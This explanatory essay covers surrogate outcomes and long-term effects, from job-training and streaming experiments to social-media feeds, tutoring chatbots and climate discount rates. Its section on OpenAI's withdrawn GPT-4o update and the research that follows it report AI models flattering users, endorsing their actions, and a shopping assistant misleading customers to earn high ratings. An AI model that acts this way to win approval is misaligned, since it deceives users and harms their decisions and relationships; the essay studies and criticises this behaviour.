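In the simplest case, the estimated long-term effect is a weighted sum of short-term effects, with weights that come from data. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each maths point goes with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the chance of finishing school, and each reading point with a rise of 1 percentage point, the estimated effect on that chance is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

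The estimate is right under three assumptions. The treatment must be as good as random, which a proper experiment ensures. The surrogates together must meet Prentice's condition. They must also predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Researchers cannot check the last two assumptions with these datasets, because neither contains the treatment, the surrogates and the outcome for the same people. If either fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with an effect of any size.

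### Nine years of job training from eighteen months of data

To test the method, Athey and colleagues used an experiment from the 1980s in which California randomly offered welfare recipients help finding work. Researchers had followed participants for 36 quarters, or nine years. In Riverside County, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period.

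Athey and colleagues put this answer aside and tried to recover it from the early results. They built the surrogate index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, using employment, earnings and welfare payments as surrogates. For comparison, they also tried a naive method, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue:

| Quarters of Riverside data | Naive estimate (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
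|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The naive estimate stays far too high for years because the programme's large early effect faded. With six quarters of data, the surrogate index comes within 0.3 points of the true value. This is impressive given that Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other sites put more emphasis on training.

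But someone in the 1980s would not have known to wait six quarters, because only the nine-year results showed that this was long enough. After three quarters, the index gave an estimate a third too low, and people in the programme were still doing better than their surrogates predicted. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of surrogates that have worked in past studies, so that researchers could use the same six quarters for the next job-training programme. This would help more with programmes that resemble the old ones than with new kinds.

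### When the surrogate improves and people do worse

A surrogate can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose a news app tries more sensational headlines and uses clicks in the first week as a surrogate for whether people still use the app a year later:

| | Old headlines | New headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Users who click in the first week | 40% | 60% |
| Clickers who still use the app after a year | 80% | 70% |
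| Non-clickers who still use the app after a year | 50% | 40% |
| All users who still use the app after a year | 62% | 58% |

The new headlines increase clicks by 20 percentage points. Under either version, users who click are 30 points more likely to stay than users who don't. A surrogate index built on the old data would predict a retention gain of 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, but retention falls by 4 points because the new headlines make both groups more likely to leave. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

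Here Prentice's condition fails because the headlines affect people in a way that clicks do not capture. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that the paradox can also arise when the whole effect passes through the surrogate. For example, people with more free time may click more and also stay longer. An analyst without data on free time will conclude that clicking makes people stay. If extra clicks make people slightly less likely to stay, a change that increases clicks will drive users away while the forecast improves.

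The best-known real case comes from medicine. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, so doctors prescribed them, hoping to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients whose extra beats one of the drugs had already suppressed, then randomly assigned each patient to that drug or a placebo.

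*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported that over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Finding this danger took a randomised trial that counted deaths. Checking the surrogate more carefully would not have revealed it, because the drugs had affected patients' heartbeats as doctors expected.

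### How often do short tests lead to the right decision?

A company deciding whether to launch a feature can tolerate a rough estimate if it leads to the right choice. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked whether early estimates do this, using 200 past tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms that compared 1,098 new versions with existing ones. They used the first 14 days of each test to predict the average daily outcome over 63 days, then compared the launch decisions Netflix would have made from the predictions with those it would have made from the full results.

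Launch decisions based on the surrogate index matched those based on the 63-day results about 95% of the time. Of the versions the index would have launched, 79% also qualified on the 63-day results, but the index would have launched only 65% of the versions that qualified. These figures imply that about one version in ten qualified, so never launching anything would have matched the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time. The 79% and 65% are therefore more informative than the 95%.

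The index never favoured a version that did significantly worse over 63 days. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix should accept the missed improvements because shorter tests let it try more ideas. Netflix would need about 50% more tests to find the same number of improvements, and two-week tests leave room for up to four times as many tests. This is reasonable if good ideas are plentiful and tests are easy to run. But 63 days is a short period for judging long-term effects, and the first 14 days make up 22% of the average that the index was predicting.

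*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used data from the Boston Globe, which wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer discounts. After the first month, the researchers could not distinguish the surrogate index's estimates of the effect on 18-month revenue from the actual effect. Discounts chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing policy. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between the index-based policy and one based on the true outcome had little statistical power, so it could have missed a meaningful difference.

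A surrogate can also look more reliable in past tests than it is. If one group happens to contain more enthusiasts, it will have both more clicks this week and more visits in two months, even when the change being tested does nothing. Across many small tests, the estimated short-term and long-term effects will then rise and fall together by chance. One solution is to split the users in each test at random and compare the short-term effect in one half with the long-term effect in the other, because the halves have the same true effect but different chance imbalances.

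Choosing among decision rules has a similar problem, because the rule that scores best on noisy data tends to look better than it is. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to compare rules by the total gain each would have brought, and applies it to 123 past Netflix tests. The comparison favoured a new short-term metric over the one Netflix had been using. Netflix adopted the new metric and had computed it for 257 tests by the time the paper was written.

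The latest evidence is less favourable to the surrogate index. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, studied 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found signs that both Prentice's condition and comparability fail there. One reason is that a change to an app usually stays in place, so it can keep affecting people after the surrogates are measured.

Hartog and colleagues' alternative learns directly from the effects in earlier experiments. To predict a new experiment's effect on day 55, it finds past experiments whose effects followed a similar path over the first 20 days, then fits a model to their later effects. If those effects had usually halved by day 55, it would predict roughly the same for the new one. Hartog and colleagues report that its predictions were more accurate than those of competing methods. But the approach requires many completed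 long experiments, which few companies have.

Participants in the 2026 workshop thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run. They also found that it was often hard to find a better surrogate than the short-term value of the metric they cared about. They mentioned exceptions, including changes to content quality and pricing. On the radio service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer ads could more than double between two months and a year. When researchers there tried to estimate the long-term effect from ordinary records, some methods got its sign wrong.

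Reversals may be more common than the workshop's participants thought, because companies usually stop tests that start badly and so seldom find out whether a poor start would have turned into a long-term gain. Surrogates are also subject to Goodhart's law, meaning that a surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once a team tries to raise it. One participant described a team that notices a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days.

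### Do feeds change political attitudes?

Most of these studies concern visits, clicks or revenue, which companies record automatically. Researchers who want to know how a feed changes people's opinions have to ask them. At a 2024 seminar, Joseph Konstan, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, called for more long-running experiments on recommender systems, partly because there is too little theory to predict the systems' effects (Bauer, Said and Zangerle, *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*).

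The largest experiments on political attitudes took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that replaced the ranked feeds of thousands of consenting users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. But surveys found no significant change in how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics.

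Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They showed people about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources and detected no effect on attitudes such as hostility towards the other party.

These experiments are good evidence that changing an adult's feed for three months during an election does not greatly change their politics. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of feeds over years. Suppose a feed shifts an attitude by 0.01 standard deviations every three months (a standard deviation is a common measure of how much people's answers vary). With 23,000 people in two equal groups, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.013, so the experiment would probably miss the shift. If the shift continued at the same rate for ten years, it would reach 0.4 standard deviations.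 Nobody knows whether effects add up this way, and a three-month experiment cannot show whether they do.

The participants had also used ranked feeds for years, so switching the ranking off might have come too late to undo its effects. Everyone else's feed stayed the same, so if ranked feeds encourage politicians to write angrier posts, people with a chronological feed would still have seen them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news. The ranked feed in the experiment was therefore not the usual one.

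A more recent experiment on X suggests that switching a ranking on and switching it off can have different effects. In 2023, working without the company's help, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some questions, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on people who had been using the ranked feed. Neither change had a significant effect on which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

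Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists, and that they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so the ranking still had some influence on what people saw. This could also explain why the Meta experiments found so little, since their participants had already built their lists of friends and pages while using ranked feeds.

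The comparison between switching on and switching off is less certain than either result alone, because the researchers did not choose which feed people had used before the experiment. People who had opted for the chronological feed may have been easier to influence for some other reason. For people who switched to the ranked feed, the experiment also did not measure opinions after they switched back, so it cannot show how long their new opinions lasted. Researchers could test this by adapting Google's post-period, returning everyone to the same feed and surveying them again several months later.

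## What happens when a system is trained on immediate feedback?

A seven-week experiment on a feed yields a few survey answers from each participant. In that time, a feed that shows someone 200 posts a day makes nearly 10,000 records of whether she clicked. Training adjusts a model's predictions to fit the data, so a system with both kinds of data learns mostly from the clicks.

Later outcomes are also hard to trace to a cause. Each click belongs to a single post, but if the woman deletes the app after a year, the company has 73,000 posts that might explain why.

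An effect that never enters the data has no influence on what the system learns, however large the effect is. Suppose one video gives a viewer a benefit of 5 tonight but a harm of 8 from lost sleep, while another gives her a benefit of 4 and no harm. A system that learns only from tonight's reactions will choose the first video, even if the harm from lost sleep is 80.

Companies do have longer-term goals, but one that wants people to stay for years may still run a feed trained mainly on clicks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. It reports that engineers at these platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after a one- or two-week test, and that teams have goals that run for six to twelve months.

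Immediate feedback is still useful. Starting in 2016, Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Several platforms reported that people with such feeds were less likely to keep using the service, even over months or years. Ranking by predicted engagement clearly increases use, but whether more use leaves people better off is less clear.

### A person with two selves

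*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. A guest eats a whole bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

Their model gives a person two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while the reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. The model uses four numbers:

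- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she could have done elsewhere in the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that she is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

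She stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that she would like to leave, but she stays as long as each item hooks her. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs her *W*. So:

expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, making the content more moreish has these effects:

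| Chance that an item hooks her (*p*) | Length of a visit (items) | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would have an expected benefit of −9, so the reflective self never opens the app. A company that tracked only visit length would see it nearly double, then suddenly drop to zero.

Longer visits can also come with greater benefit. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to about 0.947, visits again last 19 items, but the benefit is 19 instead of 1. The company would see the same average length in both cases.

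Many changes probably make content both more enjoyable and harder to leave. Suppose that *v* = 2 + *p*. The benefit then peaks at about 14.7, when *p* is about 0.68 and visits last about 12 items. A company that maximises the length of visits would keep raising *p* to about 0.95, where visits last nearly 30 items and the benefit is zero.

The company in this model wants to help its users and has no interest in profit. It fails because it treats what users do as evidence of what they want. It could learn more by checking how many people open the app, since longer visits from fewer people suggest moreish content. It could also suggest a break. People who are still interested will carry on, so if many leave then, they were probably staying only because they found it hard to stop.

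The model assumes that the reflective self is right about what is good for the person. That is questionable, because someone who planned to watch for ten minutes and happily stayed for an hour may have planned badly. The model also leaves out any effect of past use on later preferences.

### What people click and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten latest from accounts the person followed, mixed them together, and asked the person about each one.

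People wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked tweets expressed much more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17), but they also made readers slightly happier (0.12).

Using people's stated preferences instead created another problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by their own answers, the feed became calmer and less partisan, but mostly because the new ranking removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced this hostility without increasing one-sided content.

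*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of 715 American users of X, also found a mismatch between the ranked feed and users' stated values. It attributes the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with.

The Twitter study compared the two feeds at a single point in time. It shows that what people click on differs from what they say they want, but not which of the two better predicts how they will feel a year later.

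### Fewer notifications, more visits

Facebook tested sending one group of people only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. At first these people used Facebook less, but the company continued the experiment for a year and their use gradually recovered. By the end they were using Facebook more than people who got the usual number of notifications, according to the data scientists' account quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). The data scientists concluded that people who were interrupted less came back more of their own accord. Their account gives no sample size or effect size, so the eventual gain may have been small.

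People may click on an app's alert when they were going to open the app anyway, so a system that chooses alerts by predicted clicks will send many that make no difference. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer alerts, with no decline in engagement, after it started targeting them by how much they would change what people did.

Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, including those that resembled tabloid stories, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more than a comparison group by the third month. In 2012, YouTube added watch time to an objective based on clicks. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the site in the long run.

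Companies chose to publicise these results, so they may not be typical. They are good evidence that optimising for clicks can make a company lose some of its users, but they measure only use and do not show whether people who came back more often were better off.

### Better practice, worse exams

Education allows a more direct test, because an exam measures what pupils know rather than how much they used a product. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In four maths sessions, pupils practised problems and then took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, a tutoring version, or only their books and notes.

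| | Practice score, compared with no chatbot | Exam score, compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils often used the standard chatbot to get answers. They did not realise that they had learned less, so a company that relied on their ratings would have missed the problem.

The tutoring version gave hints and avoided giving full answers. Its instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and common mistakes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the hints from the effect of greater accuracy. The tutoring version largely prevented the loss, but a 127% gain in practice produced no detectable gain in the exam.

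Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks using a Python library new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, though this could have been chance. On a quiz afterwards, that group averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations.

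Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. The programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. The sample was small, and because the quiz followed immediately, the experiment does not show whether the gap would last. The loss also matters less to someone who only needs the library once.

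### OpenAI's withdrawn update

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as soon as they read it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it excessively agreeable. The updated model praised poor ideas, validated people's doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Developers train such models with reward signals, which are scores that training is designed to increase. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

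Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 10 and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal scores them 4 and 9. If the total score is a weighted average of the two signals, the honest answer scores higher until the weight on the thumbs signal passes about 44%, after which the flattering answer does. Changing the weight alone can therefore reverse the behaviour the model learns.

OpenAI's tests before release had a similar weakness. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, though outsiders cannot check it by retraining the model without the thumbs signal.

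Later experiments suggest why users' ratings may fail to correct this problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again, so training on such ratings would encourage more flattery. The researchers measured reactions and intentions straight after the conversation, so the results do not show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

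Evidence about dependence over longer periods is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Mengying Fang, Auren Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Heavier users reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less contact with other people. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, but people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

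### Asking users for better feedback

One remedy is to ask people what they think of a post or video. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used these surveys in ranking, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the person's time. A platform can show the questions to a random sample of users, including people who rarely click on anything. Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that adding survey answers to engagement signals increases the number of people who stay.

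Few people see a survey, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in actual answers. Ranking changes also seldom affect people's overall satisfaction or wellbeing enough for an ordinary test to detect.

The choice of survey question also matters. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people how likely they were to return to a platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers, collected in 18 countries, predicted next-day return better than clicks or answers about whether a video had been worth the person's time. Using predicted answers in the ranking increased engagement, return visits and content quality in a 14-day test.

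This is useful to a company that wants people to come back, but it does not show that they benefit. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot, so their answers to a question like Meta's could have favoured it.

### Waiting until people know the result

Kaiqu Liang, Haimin Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting ratings after people have seen the consequences of a chatbot's advice. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) gives the example of a customer who wants a television with a particular feature. A shopping assistant implies that one television has it, and the pleased customer gives a high rating, then takes the television home and finds that the feature is missing.

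Waiting for every customer to see how the advice turned out would make training very slow, so Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate what happens next. They then train the assistant on hindsight ratings, which are based on the simulated result. In simulated shopping tasks, training on immediate ratings increased customers' satisfaction but made their outcomes worse. Training on hindsight ratings improved the outcomes. Participants in online experiments also achieved their goals more often with the assistant trained on hindsight ratings.

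Simulated hindsight suits advice whose results soon become clear and are easy to simulate. Whether a television has a feature, for example, is a matter of fact. Predicting whether a pupil will understand algebra next year is much harder, and a wrong simulation would train the system toward the wrong behaviour, as a poor surrogate would.

### Ranking with long-term limits

A company can set a limit or target over a longer period instead of predicting every late effect. Brantley, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints*, give examples such as capping the number of push messages a person receives each week, or giving local artists half of all recommendations on a music service. Users could also set targets, such as buying at least 30% of their products from local suppliers.

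The system keeps a running total of its progress and considers it whenever it makes a new ranking. Its objective is the total engagement minus a penalty for any shortfall at the end:

objective = total engagement − penalty × shortfall

Meeting a target across many rankings, rather than within each one, can reduce the loss in engagement. Suppose a music service makes two lists of two songs each, and half of the four songs must be local. Each local song lowers predicted engagement by 0.5 in the first list, but only by 0.05 in the second. Putting one in each list lowers the total by 0.55, while putting both in the second lowers it by 0.10. But the service has to make the first list without knowing what the second request will be. Brantley and colleagues developed three methods for making such choices. All three performed well on synthetic and real data, with different trade-offs between efficiency,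 robustness and planning ahead.

The methods can meet a target with little loss of engagement, but someone still has to choose the target. A cap of five notifications a week will not benefit people if they would have been better off with one.

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that chatbots need constraints too, because users' immediate satisfaction can fail to reflect their long-term learning and autonomy. In their proposal, a chatbot could sometimes ask a question, admit uncertainty or decline to answer, even if a direct answer would please the user more. If a pupil wants help with homework, for example, the chatbot could ask whether she wants a hint or the solution.

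### What developers have promised

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares more about whether people get what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits are a better measure of usefulness than session length if people decide to come back after some thought. People may also come back for flattery, though, which would make return visits a less reassuring sign.

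Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should consider users' long-term wellbeing and be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about them is. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should respond differently if the person has said she wants to improve her skills.

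Such promises give outsiders a standard for judging the companies. They are much weaker than evidence, because neither document commits its company to publishing how users' skills or relationships change over a year.

### Is it paternalistic to override a click?

All these remedies can give people less of what they would choose in the moment. An adult who prefers gossip to science may reasonably object if a company decides she ought to watch something better. The company may also be wrong about what is good for her.

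Stray and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a platform can infer that someone has an eating disorder and research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her. They ask whether the platform may, or even must, withhold videos that she wants to see. Doing so might protect her, but the platform would be acting against her stated wishes based on a guess about her health.

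A common reply is that people often want limits on their own behaviour. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some participants in a smartphone experiment an optional tool for setting daily limits on their apps. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool reduced the use of tempting apps such as Facebook and Instagram by about 16%. In terms of the two-selves model, the reflective self used the tool to restrain the impulsive self.

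This supports giving people such tools more strongly than it supports limits that a company imposes without asking. Cunningham and colleagues also report that few people use the controls platforms already offer, so optional controls leave many people unaffected. A break reminder on by default would reach more people and still let them continue.

Ranking by clicks favours what a person wants at the moment of clicking, so it is not neutral either. A platform could offer a setting that hides dieting videos and lets users choose how long to wait before any change to it takes effect. Someone with an eating disorder could use it without the platform having to infer her diagnosis. But the setting would not help anyone who never found it, and a person who chose a one-day wait could still turn it off during a bad week.

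## How much should later outcomes count against earlier ones?

Someone who hides dieting videos from herself has decided that next month matters more than tonight. Designers make a similar decision for everyone who uses their systems. A company that launches whatever wins a two-week test gives no weight to what happens afterward, unless it uses the early results to predict later ones.

Systems that learn from sequences of decisions usually have an explicit discount factor. If engineers set it at 0.99 a day, a harm one year away keeps 0.99<sup>365</sup>, or just over 2.5%, of its weight. If lost sleep will do 80 of harm in a year's time, that harm counts as about 2, so the system accepts it for a benefit of 3 tonight. For the harm to keep half its weight, the daily factor would have to be about 0.998. Engineers often choose the discount factor to make training more stable, without considering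 how much next year matters.

Economists usually use an annual discount rate instead, which sets how quickly an outcome's value falls with delay. At a rate of *r*, the value of an outcome *t* years away is divided by (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. A daily factor of 0.99 is equivalent to an annual rate of about 3,800%. Governments use discount rates to decide whether a flood barrier or a pollution rule is worth its cost, and mostly argue about rates between 1% and 7%.

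### The Ramsey rule

Much of that argument relies on a formula from a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher:

*r* = δ + η*g*

- δ is the rate of pure time preference, which is how much less wellbeing counts for each year of delay, just because it comes later.
- *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, or how fast people are getting richer.
- η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

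The rule comes from comparing a dollar today with a dollar in *t* years. Pure time preference divides the value of later wellbeing by (1 + δ)<sup>*t*</sup>. By then people will be (1 + *g*)<sup>*t*</sup> times as rich, so an extra dollar will add only 1/(1 + *g*)<sup>η*t*</sup> as much wellbeing as it does now. The annual rate that combines both effects satisfies 1 + *r* = (1 + δ)(1 + *g*)<sup>η</sup>. For small percentages, *r* is very close to δ + η*g*.

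Only δ discounts wellbeing itself. The other term, the wealth effect, discounts money because richer people need it less. Lost sleep will not hurt a teenager in 2060 any less because her family has more money, so applying the full rate to it would be a mistake. The British government accepts this reasoning for health, which it discounts at 1.5% a year instead of the usual 3.5%. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends that officials instead convert health into money, let its value rise over time, and then apply the ordinary rate. If the value rises by 2% a year, the result is nearly the same as under the 1.5% rate.

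### Why Stern and Nordhaus disagreed

In 2006, a review led by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government called for large, early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist who pioneered the modelling of climate policy, thought the cuts should start more gradually. Much of the difference came from their discount rates. A loss of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate of 1.4%, but only about $4,700 at 5.5%, the rate that Nordhaus's values give if consumption grows by 2% a year. The following table changes one term at a time:

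| | δ | η | *g* | Discount rate | Value today of losing $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| With Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| With his η as well | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| With 2% growth as well | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Each step divides the value by 3.5 to 4, so by this measure pure time preference accounts for only about a third of the gap. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives Nordhaus's long-term rate as 4.5%, which is the rate his parameters produce if growth slows to 1.5%. At that rate, the loss is worth about $12,300.

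Growth is a forecast that can eventually be checked against what happens. Pure time preference is an ethical judgement, at least for anyone who asks how much future people should count. The remaining term, η, is partly empirical and partly ethical, because it can represent both how much people benefit from extra money, which researchers can study, and how much a society objects to inequality.

A stronger objection to inequality, expressed as a higher η, reduces the weight of the future if our descendants will be richer than we are, because favouring the poor then means favouring us. It increases that weight if they will be poorer. With Stern's δ, an η of 2 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, the discount rate is −1.9%, so a loss counts for more the later it comes.

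### Uncertainty is a separate matter

The probability assigned to a later outcome already accounts for how hard it is to predict. A 10% chance of a harm of 100 counts as an expected harm of 10, whether the harm would happen tomorrow or in fifty years. People often defend discounting on the grounds that the distant future is hard to predict, but discounting the 10 for that reason counts the same uncertainty twice. Uncertainty also does not grow at a steady rate. We can predict that certain nuclear waste will still be radioactive in a thousand years more confidently than we can predict who will win the next election.

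One reason to discount later benefits is the chance that nobody will be around to receive them. If a catastrophe has the same chance of ending civilisation every year, the expected value of later benefits falls at a steady rate. Stern set δ, his rate of pure time preference, at 0.1% a year for this reason, which implies a 90% chance of surviving the next century. The British government's discount rate includes 1% for catastrophic risk, which cuts the weight of a benefit in 100 years by nearly two thirds. Both figures are forecasts, so people can dispute them with evidence.

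Uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate. Suppose that in fifty years people are equally likely to be twice as rich as today or half as rich. With an η of 1, an extra dollar will then do either half or twice as much good as it does now, or 1.25 times as much on average. The dollar is therefore worth more to them than to us, even though they will be richer on average. In the version of the Ramsey rule that Drupp and colleagues give for random yearly growth with variance σ², this effect lowers the rate by ½η(η + 1)σ².

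Freeman and Groom recommend lowering the British discount rate by half a percentage point to account for the risk of severe economic shocks. They would use an even lower rate for projects such as pandemic preparations, which do the most good when the economy is doing badly.

### Does later wellbeing count for less?

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that, viewed impartially, the date of someone's happiness makes no difference to its value. Ramsey agreed. He set δ to zero in the paper that introduced the rule, and blamed discounting later enjoyments on a weak imagination. Derek Parfit argued that if someone shoots an arrow into a wood and it hits a stranger, the stranger's distance is no excuse, and he saw no reason to treat distance in time differently. John Broome has made similar arguments about climate change.

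Even a small δ greatly reduces the weight given to outcomes in the distant future. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now.

The usual objection to treating all generations equally is that the present one would have to sacrifice too much. Investment turns a small sacrifice now into a larger benefit later, and many later generations would benefit. In a simple economy without technological progress, where investment earns a return of *r*, the best share of output to save is (1 − δ/*r*)/η. The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that with Stern's values and a return of 4%, people should save 97.5% of output. Raising η to 2 lowers this to about 49%, which is still far more than most countries save.

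Technological progress would reduce these figures, because it makes later people richer without any sacrifice. A defender of zero time preference can also distinguish how good an outcome is from how much anyone is obliged to give up to bring it about. Most people think a stranger's life is worth as much as their own, but they don't think they have to donate both kidneys to save a stranger. On this view, the present generation may decline to save half its income, but it should admit that saving that much would have produced more good.

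Kenneth Arrow, another economist, was unwilling to ask so much of one generation and concluded that people may give extra weight to themselves and those close to them. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) quotes a philosopher who similarly thinks it acceptable, and often required, "to give greater weight to the concerns of those nearer and dearer to us".

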